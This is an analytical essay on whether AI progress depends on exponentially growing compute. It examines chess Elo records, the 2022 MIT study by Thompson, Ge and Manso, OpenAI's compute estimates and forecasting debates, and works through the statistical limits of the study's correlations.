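# Does AI progress depend on exponentially growing compute? The evidence from chess, the 2022 MIT study and language models

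## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In artificial intelligence (AI), *compute* means the amount of calculation a system uses. Since the late 1950s, the compute behind prominent AI systems has grown exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant factor each year, and the systems have become far more capable. Many researchers and forecasters conclude that steady progress in AI depends on this exponential growth. They often cite computer chess, which has a numerical measure of playing strength and records going back to 1957. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), an MIT working paper, extended the argument from chess to Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

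### Compute and why it grew

A convenient measure of a chess program's compute is the number of positions it examines per second. For a neural network, a system that learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers to fit examples, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is what developers use once to build a model, and inference compute is what the model uses each time it runs. A classical chess engine does nearly all its calculating at inference because it searches afresh before every move, whereas a language model needs a great deal of both training and inference compute.

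In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an estimate of the computation used to train well-known AI systems. Where a research paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise it worked from the number of chips and the days of training, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012 that trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations.) OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, a small margin compared with the growth it found. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling about every 3.4 months. OpenAI later added results from 1959 to 2012, when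 compute doubled about every two years. At that older pace, training compute would have grown roughly sixfold over the same five years.

The older pace is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the falling cost of calculation. Cheaper calculation cannot explain a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed some of the increase to specialised chips and most of it to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch, told TIME that attitudes changed around 2010, when developers came to believe that larger models would be worth the expense. In the older fields, too, Thompson and colleagues found that system designers had "paid handsomely" to increase their compute faster than hardware improved.

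As chips get cheaper, a constant budget buys more compute every year. If growth depends on higher spending instead, someone has to approve a larger bill each time, and eventually the bill is as large as a company's whole research budget.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI progress depends on exponentially growing compute" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

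The *shape claim* is that each equal improvement in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If going from 1 unit of compute to 10 improves performance by some amount, the next improvement of that size requires going from 10 to 100. Thompson and colleagues make this claim when they write that linear improvements in results require exponential increases in computing power.

The *share claim* is that growth in compute produced most of the progress in AI so far, and that better methods, more data and other factors produced the rest.

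The *necessity claim* is that progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing, which has not yet happened. Thompson and colleagues expect slower progress in many areas as growth in computing power slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a more recent version of the claim. It uses the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. This result assumes that both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 and that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. The model rules out runaway improvement through software alone by assumption, so anyone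 who thinks such improvement is possible has reason to dispute that assumption.

The *sufficiency claim* is that more compute would bring progress even without new methods. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came close to making this claim in a remark quoted by Willison (2024). Karpathy said that after the 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", though possibly not forever. In about 2011, by contrast, he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives an example from the same period. The winning entry of 2007 in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody then had a standard way to get a better answer by using the same compute for one larger model. Whether compute is sufficient therefore depends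 on the methods available at the time. OpenAI's own list of important results from modest compute supports this. It includes the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. That is about 15 times AlexNet's total, whereas AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times AlexNet's total in the same year.

An invented case shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a chess program gains 200 rating points from every tenfold increase in compute, on slow machines and fast ones alike. Over ten years its programmers move it to hardware ten times faster and also rewrite the part that judges positions, and its rating rises by 1,000 points. The shape claim is true of this program, but the share claim is false, since hardware contributed only 200 of the 1,000 points (if the two gains simply add). Whether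 the faster hardware was necessary depends on how the programmers found their rewrite. If they worked it out with pencil and paper, the program would still have gained 800 points on the old hardware. If they found it by playing millions of test games that only the faster machine could get through, the program would have gained almost nothing on the old hardware, even though the direct share of the faster hardware was only a fifth.

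### Elo ratings, logarithms and power laws

The chess record comes in Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only differences between ratings have meaning, and only within one pool of players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players get 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76.

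Thompson and colleagues associate a tenfold increase in a chess program's compute with a gain of 242 points, the most important rating difference for this subject. With D = 242, the exponent is −0.605 and 10^(−0.605) is about 0.25, so the expected score is 1/1.25, or about 0.80. The stronger program therefore scores about four points for every one its opponent scores. It could do this by winning 80 games in a hundred and losing 20, or by winning 60 and drawing 40, and the rating difference would be the same.

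If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, the relationship is *log-linear*, performance = a + b × log10(compute), where b is the gain per tenfold increase. Economists more often assume a *power law*, performance = k × compute^α, in which each tenfold increase multiplies performance by a fixed factor. The table compares the compute needed for each level of performance under a log-linear relationship with b = 1 and a power law with α = 0.5.

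| Performance | Compute needed, log-linear | Compute needed, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 25 |

Returns diminish in both columns, since each further step takes more compute than the last, but equal steps require exponential growth in compute only in the log-linear column. If compute grows tenfold every few years, the log-linear system gains one point in each period, so its performance rises in a straight line over time. The power-law system's performance multiplies by about 3.2 in each period, so it grows exponentially. Forecasters use both forms. The title of a 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, describes a power law for METR's time horizon, with an α of about 0.7.

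Which of the two relationships one finds can depend on the unit of measurement. In chess, Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If the same results are restated as odds against a fixed opponent, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute becomes a fourfold increase in the odds, which is a power law with α of about 0.6. There are reasons to prefer Elo as the measure of chess skill, but a claim about the shape of the relationship is incomplete without the scale.

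One reader of a forum post called *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* objected that the shape of such curves comes from how people build AI tests. Developers publish tests that current systems cannot yet pass, and on any fixed test the room for improvement shrinks as scores rise, so the curve flattens however fast the systems improve. The objection is weaker for chess, because Elo ratings have no maximum.

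### How the claim entered AI forecasting

Forecasters immediately disagreed about what OpenAI's analysis implied. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the responses of two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ryan Carey pointed out that the compute one dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects. Rising spending made up the difference, and he thought even the largest companies could sustain that rise for no more than about two and a half years. Ben Garfinkel was more pessimistic. He reasoned that if the progress already observed had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase would probably achieve less than observers had assumed.

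The post's author preferred an optimistic reading and expressed the disagreement as an equation: capability = compute × algorithms. If compute turns out to be larger than expected, one can raise the estimate of capability or lower the estimate of algorithms. Garfinkel lowered the estimate of algorithms, which is the natural choice if capability is already well known from results. The author replied that it is not. This reasoning is sound, but it also shows that a measurement of compute settles little by itself.

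In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a computer scientist and pioneer of machine learning by trial and reward, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". He attributed this ultimately to the falling cost of computation. In his account, researchers plan as if the compute available to them were constant, so they build in human knowledge, which helps within the span of one project. A little later, much more compute becomes available, which favours methods that can use it. One of his examples was chess. He recalled that the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on "massive, deep search", to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.

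Sutton's essay does not fully support all four claims, although people often cite it for them. He compared kinds of method during a period when computation kept getting cheaper. He did not estimate how much of the progress came from hardware, and because he took the falling cost for granted, his history cannot show what would happen without it. The essay also does not support the claim that more compute is sufficient, because in his examples the winning method was a different one that could use the extra compute.

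In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based a major forecast on compute. She estimated how much it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when somebody could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method. He argued that the arrival date depends on the available hardware, the state of knowledge about AI, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires. In his view, only the hardware gives a smooth graph, and ignorance about either of the others is enough to spoil the forecast. Cotra's model accounted for better algorithms by halving the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this implied the methods of 2006 could match any system of 2021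 if given about fifty times the compute, which he found absurd.

### Chess as evidence on both sides

The chess record has been part of these disputes since at least 2013, when Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* listed it among the contested evidence on whether self-improving AI systems would set off an accelerating "intelligence explosion".

A January 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used the shape claim to argue that machines might not improve rapidly. Computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, despite exponential growth in both computing capacity and the performance of algorithms. If designing better machines is like chess, the post argued, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T would then have grown roughly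 as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. The argument depends heavily on Elo as the measure of output, and the author acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess. Because hardware and algorithms were improving together throughout, the graph also can't show how much each contributed.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay debated the share claim. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware. He wrote that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few, and that on plausible accountings hardware growth explained more of the progress than labour growth did. The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy objected that the stock of algorithms grows even when the amount of labour is constant, because the same researchers keep adding to what they know. Shulman granted that when two series rise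 in perfect step, one cannot tell from them which contributed more. He based his case on studies that try to separate the two contributions, including Neil Thompson's work and experiments that ran old and new chess programs on old and new hardware.

Another commenter, Kosoy, took the opposite view of the same chess results. A fixed chess program's rating rises only with the logarithm of compute, so even exponential growth in compute produces only steady gains. If the same is true of AI in general, Kosoy argued, the rapid fall in the cost of compute does not establish that hardware was the main driver of progress. Kosoy also asked whether the search technique of classical chess engines could match AlphaGo at Go, given any reasonable advantage in compute. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which extra compute helps, and that new algorithms help largely by extending that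 range. He credited the resulting gains mainly to hardware, even though the algorithms had "unlocked" it. Someone who credits the gains to the algorithms could accept the same account of what happened and still reject the share claim.

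## Historical correlation: what the 2022 MIT study measured and found

Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, and his co-authors Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso set out to measure how much computing power had contributed to results in practice. Economists usually look at spending on information technology. In Zewe (2022), *Q&A*, an interview for MIT News, Thompson called spending a tough measure to use, because this year's chip may cost the same as last year's and do far more. The team therefore collected records of how much calculation particular systems could do and matched them with records of how well those systems performed. They chose chess and Go because people had long regarded both as tests of human expertise, and weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration for their economic importance.

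In each field, the researchers plotted performance against the logarithm of compute and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the average gain in performance per tenfold increase in compute.

### Why looking further ahead is expensive

It is easiest to see why such a line might be straight in chess. A classical chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates how likely the position at the end of each is to lead to a win. Programmers measure look-ahead in plies, where one ply is one move by one player.

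Suppose each player always has 10 possible moves. Looking four plies ahead means examining 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means examining 1,000,000. Two more plies therefore cost a hundred times as much. In general, if there are b moves at each turn and the program looks d plies ahead, then

positions = b^d, so d = log(positions) / log(b).

With b = 10, a tenfold increase in compute buys exactly one more ply, no matter how fast the machine already is.

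Real chess offers more choice than this. Each side has 20 possible first moves, so 400 positions can arise after one move each. Programs manage this by discarding unpromising moves early. If a program could safely ignore all but four moves at each turn, searching six plies would take 4,096 positions instead of a million, and ten times the compute would add about 1.7 plies instead of one. The compute needed still grows exponentially with depth, but better software has made each increase in compute add more depth. However, judging which moves to discard takes computing time at every position. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses far more of its compute to evaluate positions than to search deeply.

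If every additional ply adds the same number of Elo points, a program's rating rises linearly with the logarithm of its compute. The arithmetic of search shows only that depth grows with the logarithm of compute. Whether the twentieth ply adds as many points as the fifth has to be measured in games. The argument also applies only to search, so it gives no reason to expect the same relationship in weather forecasting or oil drilling.

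### Chess from 1957 to 2019

Thompson and colleagues described the chess and Go data most fully in an earlier version of the work, Manso's 2021 undergraduate thesis at the University of Brasília. No single source had the records, so Manso assembled them from books, tournament reports, magazines and online databases, and by asking programmers. He found 46 chess programs. The earliest was Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe and could play a full game, and the latest was Komodo 13.1, from 2019.

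Manso found the number of positions examined per second for 35 programs, and estimated the number for eight more from their search depth or from how many instructions their processors could execute. The main regression, which also uses a rating for each program, includes 31 programs. Up to 2006, the ratings come from games against people. After that, they come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other, because by then no human could seriously challenge them.

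This number depends on software as well as hardware, so some software changes appear in the data as changes in compute. Making the code faster raises the number on the same machine, while making the program evaluate each position more carefully lowers it, even if the program then plays better.

Over the whole period the rating of the best programs rose from 800, a novice's level, to 3,547. For comparison, the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The fitted trends are 37.6 Elo points and 38% more compute per year. Growth of 38% a year means doubling about every 26 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. The line that relates the two is

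Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second),

with an R² of 0.88. As the slope has a standard error of 16 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 209 to 276 points per tenfold increase.

Individual programs lie far from the line despite the high R² of 0.88. The typical distance in Manso's thesis is 180 Elo points. A program 180 points above the line would score about 74% against a program on the line with the same compute. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one example. It could examine 200 million positions per second. The line gives a rating of about 3,090 for that speed, some 200 points above Carlsen's record, but Deep Blue won its six-game match by only one point.

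Compute grew 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that growth corresponds to about 34 points a year, nearly all of the 37.6 that programs gained in an average year. Compute therefore seems to explain most of the progress, but the 242-point figure also includes the effect of any software improvements that happened to keep pace with compute.

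### The Deep Blue team's own rule

Thompson and colleagues compare their slope with a rule the Deep Blue team used to plan the hardware needed to beat Kasparov. The rule, which they quote from a conference abstract (Tan 1995, *Deep Blue*), was that each tenfold increase in the machine's computing speed should add 200 Elo points. That is about 60 points per doubling, compared with 73 in the MIT regression.

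The rule helps explain why the designers were so interested in speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, recalled that the project originally aimed to search about a thousand times faster than Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories that became the first program of national master strength in the early 1980s. A national master in the United States is rated at least 2,200. A thousandfold speedup is three tenfold increases, which at 200 points each would bring a machine of that strength to about 2,800, roughly Kasparov's level.

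The two figures are similar but measure slightly different things. The Deep Blue team's figure is the gain expected from running its machine faster, while the MIT slope compares different programs written over six decades. One would expect the MIT figure to be higher if newer programs also had better software, and it is, although the Deep Blue team's 200 lies only just outside the MIT confidence interval. The team also did not rely on speed alone. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credited the victory to several factors, including the search chip and parallel hardware as well as methods for searching critical lines more deeply and a complex function for evaluating positions.

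### Go

Go is much harder than chess for a search program. After one move by each player, there are about 130,000 possible positions in Go, compared with 400 in chess. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov.

The Go data needed more conversion than the chess data. Most early programs had no Elo rating, only results against human players who gave them a head start of several stones. Manso placed the traditional Go ranks on a numerical scale and subtracted one rank for each stone of handicap. For example, a program that needed a four-stone head start to play evenly against a 6-dan amateur would count as 2-dan. Professional ranks are much closer together, so he treated four of them as worth one stone. He then converted ranks to Elo points with the European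 Go Federation's table. That table ends at 2,940, so for stronger programs he used the ratings their developers had published.

These ratings come from different pools of players. DeepMind calculated AlphaGo Zero's rating of more than 5,000 from its own matches, so it may not be comparable to ratings on the European scale, and the strongest programs have a large influence on the slope.

Manso measured compute by adding up the floating-point operations per second that each program's processors could perform. This sum is the hardware's speed, not the total computation used, so it excludes the time developers spent training a program beforehand. The omission hardly matters for the programs of the 1990s, but AlphaGo and its successors owed much of their strength to neural networks already trained on millions of positions.

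The regression covers 1990 to 2018 because earlier data on compute were too sparse. It gives 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as in chess. Given the conversions, the near match could easily be a coincidence. The fit is much looser than in chess, with an R² of 0.49. In the thesis version, which had nearly the same slope, the typical program was 402 points from the line. A program that far above the line would score about 91% against one on the line with equal compute.

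The reason may be a change in method. Computer Go progressed slowly from 1986 to 2006. Programmers then adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many sample games from it, and within a few years programs reached advanced amateur level on a small board. Two programs running on equally fast machines could therefore differ greatly in strength if one was written before 2006 and the other after.

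### Weather, proteins and oil

The next table sets the other fields beside chess.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain with each tenfold increase in compute | Fit and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | R² 0.88; 31 observations |
| Go | Elo rating, mostly converted from ranks | 246 points | R² 0.49; 104 observations |
| Weather prediction | Error in temperature forecasts | One third of a degree Fahrenheit, three days ahead | R² 0.73–0.94 |
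| Protein folding | Accuracy of predicted structures | 6.7 points | 5 observations |
| Oil exploration | BP's success in drilling | 43 percentage points | Time trend removed |

The weather data concern the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which has bought increasingly large computers. A tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to only a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error in a three-day forecast, so the total improvement is substantial only because there have been so many increases. Thompson told Zewe that the compute behind weather models had grown a trillionfold, which is twelve tenfold increases. At a third of a degree each, they would reduce the error by about 4°F. He also said that forecasters had to redesign their algorithms each time to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more computing power, rather than simply moving an old program to a faster machine.

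Protein folding is the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its parts. For this problem, the study compared systems that used deep learning, including DeepMind's AlphaFold. Thompson said on a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances that academic groups had been trying deep learning on the same problem, but that DeepMind had 1,000 times more compute and that this "made all the difference". On the study's slope, a thousandfold increase in compute goes with about 20 points of accuracy. However, that slope comes from only five observations, so one or two exceptional systems can determine it. AlphaFold's designers also changed the method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of their ideas from that of their hardware.

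In oil exploration, companies use supercomputers to interpret seismic data and map the rock below the surface. The task gets harder over time because companies drill the easy wells first, so a company whose technique never improved would find less and less oil. Thompson and colleagues removed a time trend from BP's record to allow for this, and found a gain of 43 percentage points in its success rate for each tenfold increase in compute. This is the largest effect in the table and the least able to continue. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so two or three more increases of that size would reach the limit unless the remaining oil kept getting harder to find.

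### Small exponents and fast growth

Thompson and colleagues interpreted these results with a production function, the formula economists use to relate what goes into a process to what comes out:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ.

Y is output, here performance. L is labour, K is equipment other than computers, and IT is computing power. A stands for everything else that raises productivity, including better algorithms. The exponents lie between 0 and 1, so each input has diminishing returns when it grows alone.

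The researchers assumed that labour and other equipment had changed very little in comparison with computing power. NOAA's staff, for instance, fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. They therefore dropped L and K and took logarithms, which leaves

log(Y) = log(A) + γ × log(IT).

The study's estimates of the exponent γ range from 0.02 to 0.11 across the five fields, with chess at 0.05. At 0.05, doubling compute raises output by only 3.5%, and doubling output takes about a million times as much compute. Even at 0.11, doubling output takes more than 500 times as much.

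An input with such small returns can still matter a great deal if it grows fast enough, because its contribution to output growth is roughly its exponent multiplied by its growth rate. In a hypothetical organisation, labour has an exponent of 0.6 and compute 0.05. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, labour adds 0.6% to output. If compute grows by 95% a year, as it did in Go, it adds 3.4%, more than five times as much, although its exponent is one-twelfth the size. If the growth of compute then falls to 10% a year, its contribution drops to about 0.5%. The study's main economic argument is that exponential growth made up for the tiny value of each extra unit of compute, so compute's contribution depends on that growth continuing.

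The treatment of A is the weak point in this calculation. Labour and other equipment may have been nearly constant, but algorithms were not, and the researchers expected A to grow quickly. The simplified equation does not measure A separately, so if better algorithms arrived along with faster machines, γ includes part of their effect.

Applying the formula to chess also creates a problem. Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction about who would win, but it would make γ smaller. The figure of 242 points per tenfold increase would stay the same, so it is the better summary of the chess data.

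The production function is a power law, whereas the lines in the table are log-linear. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding with economic theory, which "typically assumes a power-law relationship". In the version that MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy posted in January 2023, they call the same finding "in line with economic theory". Both descriptions have some basis. The study found diminishing returns, as theory predicts, but the stronger statement about exponential growth rests on the log-linear fits. For chess, the log-linear form accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, and the power law accounts for 80% of the variation in the logarithms of ratings. Because these percentages refer to different quantities, they favour the log-linear form only weakly.

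### Figures that disagree

The paper gives two figures for the total growth of compute in three of its fields, and they are far apart.

- Chess: 10^8 in one place and 140-fold in another. At 38% a year, the first would take about 57 years and the second about 15, so they may refer to different periods.
- Go: 10^11 and 390 million-fold. Manso's thesis describes the growth since 1990 as a doubling every year. Twenty-eight doublings come to about 270 million, which is close to the smaller figure. The larger one would need more than 36 years of doubling.
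- Weather: nearly a trillionfold and 1.6 million-fold. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, the first implies an improvement of about 4°F and the second only about 2°F.

The slopes of 242 points and a third of a degree do not depend on these totals. But estimating how much of the total improvement was associated with compute requires multiplying the slope by the total growth in compute, and for weather the choice of growth figure changes the answer by a factor of two.

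The paper does not appear to have a published version, which might have resolved these differences. In June 2026 the page of Thompson's research group, MIT FutureTech, still dated the paper June 2022 and named no journal. The authors' project site, Computer Progress, also lists it as a 2022 work.

### What the authors concluded

The best-known conclusion is that computing power "explains" 49% to 94% of the improvement in the five fields. These percentages are R² values, the lowest for Go and the highest for weather prediction. R² measures how closely the observations follow the fitted line, not how much of the progress compute produced. In chess, compute grew by a factor of 10^8, which at 242 points per tenfold increase gives 1,936 points. That is about 70% of the rise from 800 to 3,547, while the R² is 0.88.

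The study also counted more than faster machines as computing power. In the thesis, Manso specified that it includes improvements that depend on greater compute, such as an algorithm that is less efficient but performs better once enough computing power is available. Thompson similarly told Zewe that much human ingenuity still goes into these fields, but that much of it is about how to harness more powerful computers. On this definition, only the remaining 12% of the variation for chess would be left for factors such as algorithms that improved independently of compute. That is hard to reconcile with experiments by a writer called Hippke, which Manso cited, in which modern chess software running on a 1994 personal computer matched Kasparov.

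The second conclusion is the shape claim, and the third is about cost. While Moore's law held, the same budget bought about ten times as much compute every six or seven years, enough to add another 242 points in chess. Without cheaper chips, the next 242 points would cost ten times as much, and the 242 after that would cost a hundred times as much. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect improvement to become "economically tenuous" in many fields as Moore's law breaks down.

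Thompson described this prospect to Zewe as "quite worrisome". He acknowledged that other kinds of innovation, such as specialised chips, could make up some of the loss, but argued that the gains from Moore's law had been so large that in many areas nothing else would fully replace them. The study could not test this necessity claim, because compute grew throughout the periods it covered.

Thompson and colleagues studied computing in general, and their 2022 paper includes no language models. In later, undated slides on language models, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson estimated separately that algorithms improve 2.8 times a year, alongside yearly factors of 1.4 for hardware and 3.6 for investment. The 2022 paper does not separate these factors. Thompson and colleagues did repeat their analysis on first differences, and they defended their causal language mainly by citing tests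 that engineers run before buying larger computers.

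## What the MIT correlations can and cannot establish

The R² of 0.88 for chess compares the scatter of the ratings around the fitted line with their total scatter, so it depends partly on which programs are in the data. It does not measure compute's share of the progress. *Diversity and its causes* recounts a similar argument about inheritance by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. He objected to inferring causes from the division of a trait's variation into genetic and environmental parts, because that division depends on the mix of genotypes and environments in the population under study.

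In the chess data, R² depends heavily on how wide a range of compute the programs cover. With a slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute and a typical distance from the line of 180 points, an R² of 0.88 implies that a typical program's compute was about a factor of 100 above or below the middle of the set. If the programs had spanned half as many tenfold increases, with the same slope and scatter, R² would have been about 0.64, even though the effect of compute on chess would have been the same.

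### Two trends that rise together

Chess software improved during the same decades as the hardware, a problem that a wide range of data does not solve. In a hypothetical example, every tenfold increase in compute adds 100 Elo points, and better software adds 20 points a year on any machine. If compute grows by 0.14 of a tenfold increase each year, as it did in the MIT data, ratings rise by 100 × 0.14 + 20 = 34 points a year, and compute causes 14 of them.

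A researcher who has only the ratings and the compute will find that 34 points go with every 0.14 of a tenfold increase. That gives a slope of 34 / 0.14, or about 243 points per tenfold increase, and a near-perfect fit. The slope is almost identical to the 242 in the MIT study, yet compute caused only 41% of this progress. In general,

slope from compute alone = true gain per tenfold increase + (software gain per year / yearly growth of log10 compute).

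Very different histories therefore produce the same graph.

| True gain per tenfold increase in compute | Software gain per year | Slope from compute alone | Share of progress that compute caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 points | 0 points | 243 points | 100% |
| 100 points | 20 points | 243 points | 41% |
| 0 points | 34 points | 243 points | 0% |

The last row is also a problem for the shape claim. Compute has no effect there, but ratings still rise in a straight line against its logarithm because ratings grew steadily while compute grew exponentially. A straight line in historical data is therefore evidence about how performance responds to compute only if compute caused the change in performance.

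Real programs do not follow such smooth trends, which helps somewhat in separating the effect of compute from that of software progress. In the chess data of Manso's thesis, a typical program used about six times more or less compute than the trend for its year. If fast and slow programs of the same year differ in strength, software progress over time cannot be the reason. But the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so little variation remains for this comparison. Including the year in the regression along with compute would raise the standard error on compute from 16 points to nearly 50, and the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 95 points either side of the estimate. Language-model data have the same problem, since compute has grown while methods have improved.

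### Changes instead of levels

One common remedy is to compare changes from one observation to the next. If compute in the invented history grows by 0.04 of a tenfold increase in one year and by 0.24 in the next, ratings rise by 4 + 20 = 24 points and then by 24 + 20 = 44. Software adds the same 20 points each year, so its contribution cancels out when the two years are compared. The extra 0.2 of a tenfold increase in compute therefore accounts for the 20 extra points, which gives the true slope of 100 points per tenfold increase.

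Thompson and colleagues report this test, known as first differences, in their supplement. For chess, the slope falls from 242 points to 93 and R² falls from 0.88 to 0.03. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard. The relationship weakens less for Go, where the slope falls from 246 points to 209 and R² is 0.24. For weather, the relationship remains significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

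At face value, a slope of 93 would mean that growth in compute added about 13 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year, or roughly a third. But the estimate is very imprecise. It is barely significant at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 200 points, so it is compatible with no effect and also with an effect nearly as large as the Deep Blue team's 200-point rule implies.

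Thompson and colleagues reply that the test detects only immediate effects. If programmers need several years to make good use of a faster machine, the gain will appear later than the increase in compute, and the test will miss it. That is plausible for gains that depend on new software, but less convincing for a chess program's direct gain from speed, because a program that searches more positions per second can look further ahead immediately. Thompson also told Zewe that performance "really jumps" when NOAA installs a bigger computer all at once. First differences should detect such a jump, but in the weather data they do so at only one forecast length.

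Errors in the records offer another explanation for the low estimates. In a comparison across eight orders of magnitude, it matters little if a program's recorded compute is wrong by a factor of two. The change between two neighbouring programs is much smaller and contains the errors of both records. Random errors in compute then shrink the estimated slope:

estimated slope = true slope × share of the variation in recorded changes that is real.

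Errors alone could reduce a slope of 242 to 93 only if they made up about 60% of the variation in the recorded changes. Given how widely programs of the same period differ in the thesis data, each record would typically have to be off by about a factor of four, which is a lot for a published search speed. Errors in the ratings lower R² and make the slope less certain, but do not push it towards zero.

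The chess test's figures are also hard to reconcile with the main regression's. The test lists 82 observations, but the main regression has 31, which can yield at most 30 changes from one program to the next. Even Manso's full set of 46 programs would yield only 45. The residual error, a measure of the typical distance from the fitted line, is 1,766, compared with 180 in the main regression. If both figures are in Elo points, the larger one is well over half of the rise in ratings since 1957. Independent errors of 180 points in each rating would produce a scatter of only about 255 points in the changes. Either the test used different data or the table contains a mistake. The chess result is therefore weak evidence that compute mattered less than the main regression suggests, and it does not confirm the 242 points.

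### What counts as an observation of compute

Positions per second also depends on software, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of hardware and software. Faster code counts as extra compute, while a slower, more careful evaluation that improves play makes a higher rating appear to come from less compute. These changes bias the slope in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the totals which was more common.

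Where Manso had only a program's search depth, he estimated its speed with a formula in which positions per second grow exponentially with depth. But a program that is good at discarding bad moves can look further ahead without examining more positions, so that skill shows up in the estimates as additional compute. This affects at most eight programs, but that is not negligible in a regression with 31 observations.

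The protein folding data has five observations, one of which is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second system for the task. With five observations, R² must exceed about 0.77 to be significant at the 5% level, and a single exceptional system can produce an R² that high. If four older systems used the same compute and each scored 60 for accuracy, and a fifth used 1,000 times as much and scored 80, the fitted line would pass through every point and rise 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same as the study's figure. The fit would be just as perfect if most of the 20-point gain came from a new method.

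### The shape depends on the scale

The shape claim faces a different difficulty, since the chess line is log-linear in Elo but a power law in odds. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, derive the connection from the Bradley-Terry model behind Elo ratings, which gives each player a strength γ. When players i and j meet,

expected score of i = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

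An Elo rating is 400 × log10(γ), where γ is playing strength. If each tenfold increase in compute adds c Elo points, strength is therefore proportional to compute^(c/400), which gives the exponent of about 0.6 for chess. Neumann and Gros observe that researchers had sometimes overlooked power laws in games because the results look log-linear in Elo.

The next table applies the chess slope to a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and then receives more compute. All three measures describe the same games.

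| Increase in compute | Elo lead | Odds in the program's favour | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 10-fold | 242 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 100-fold | 484 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
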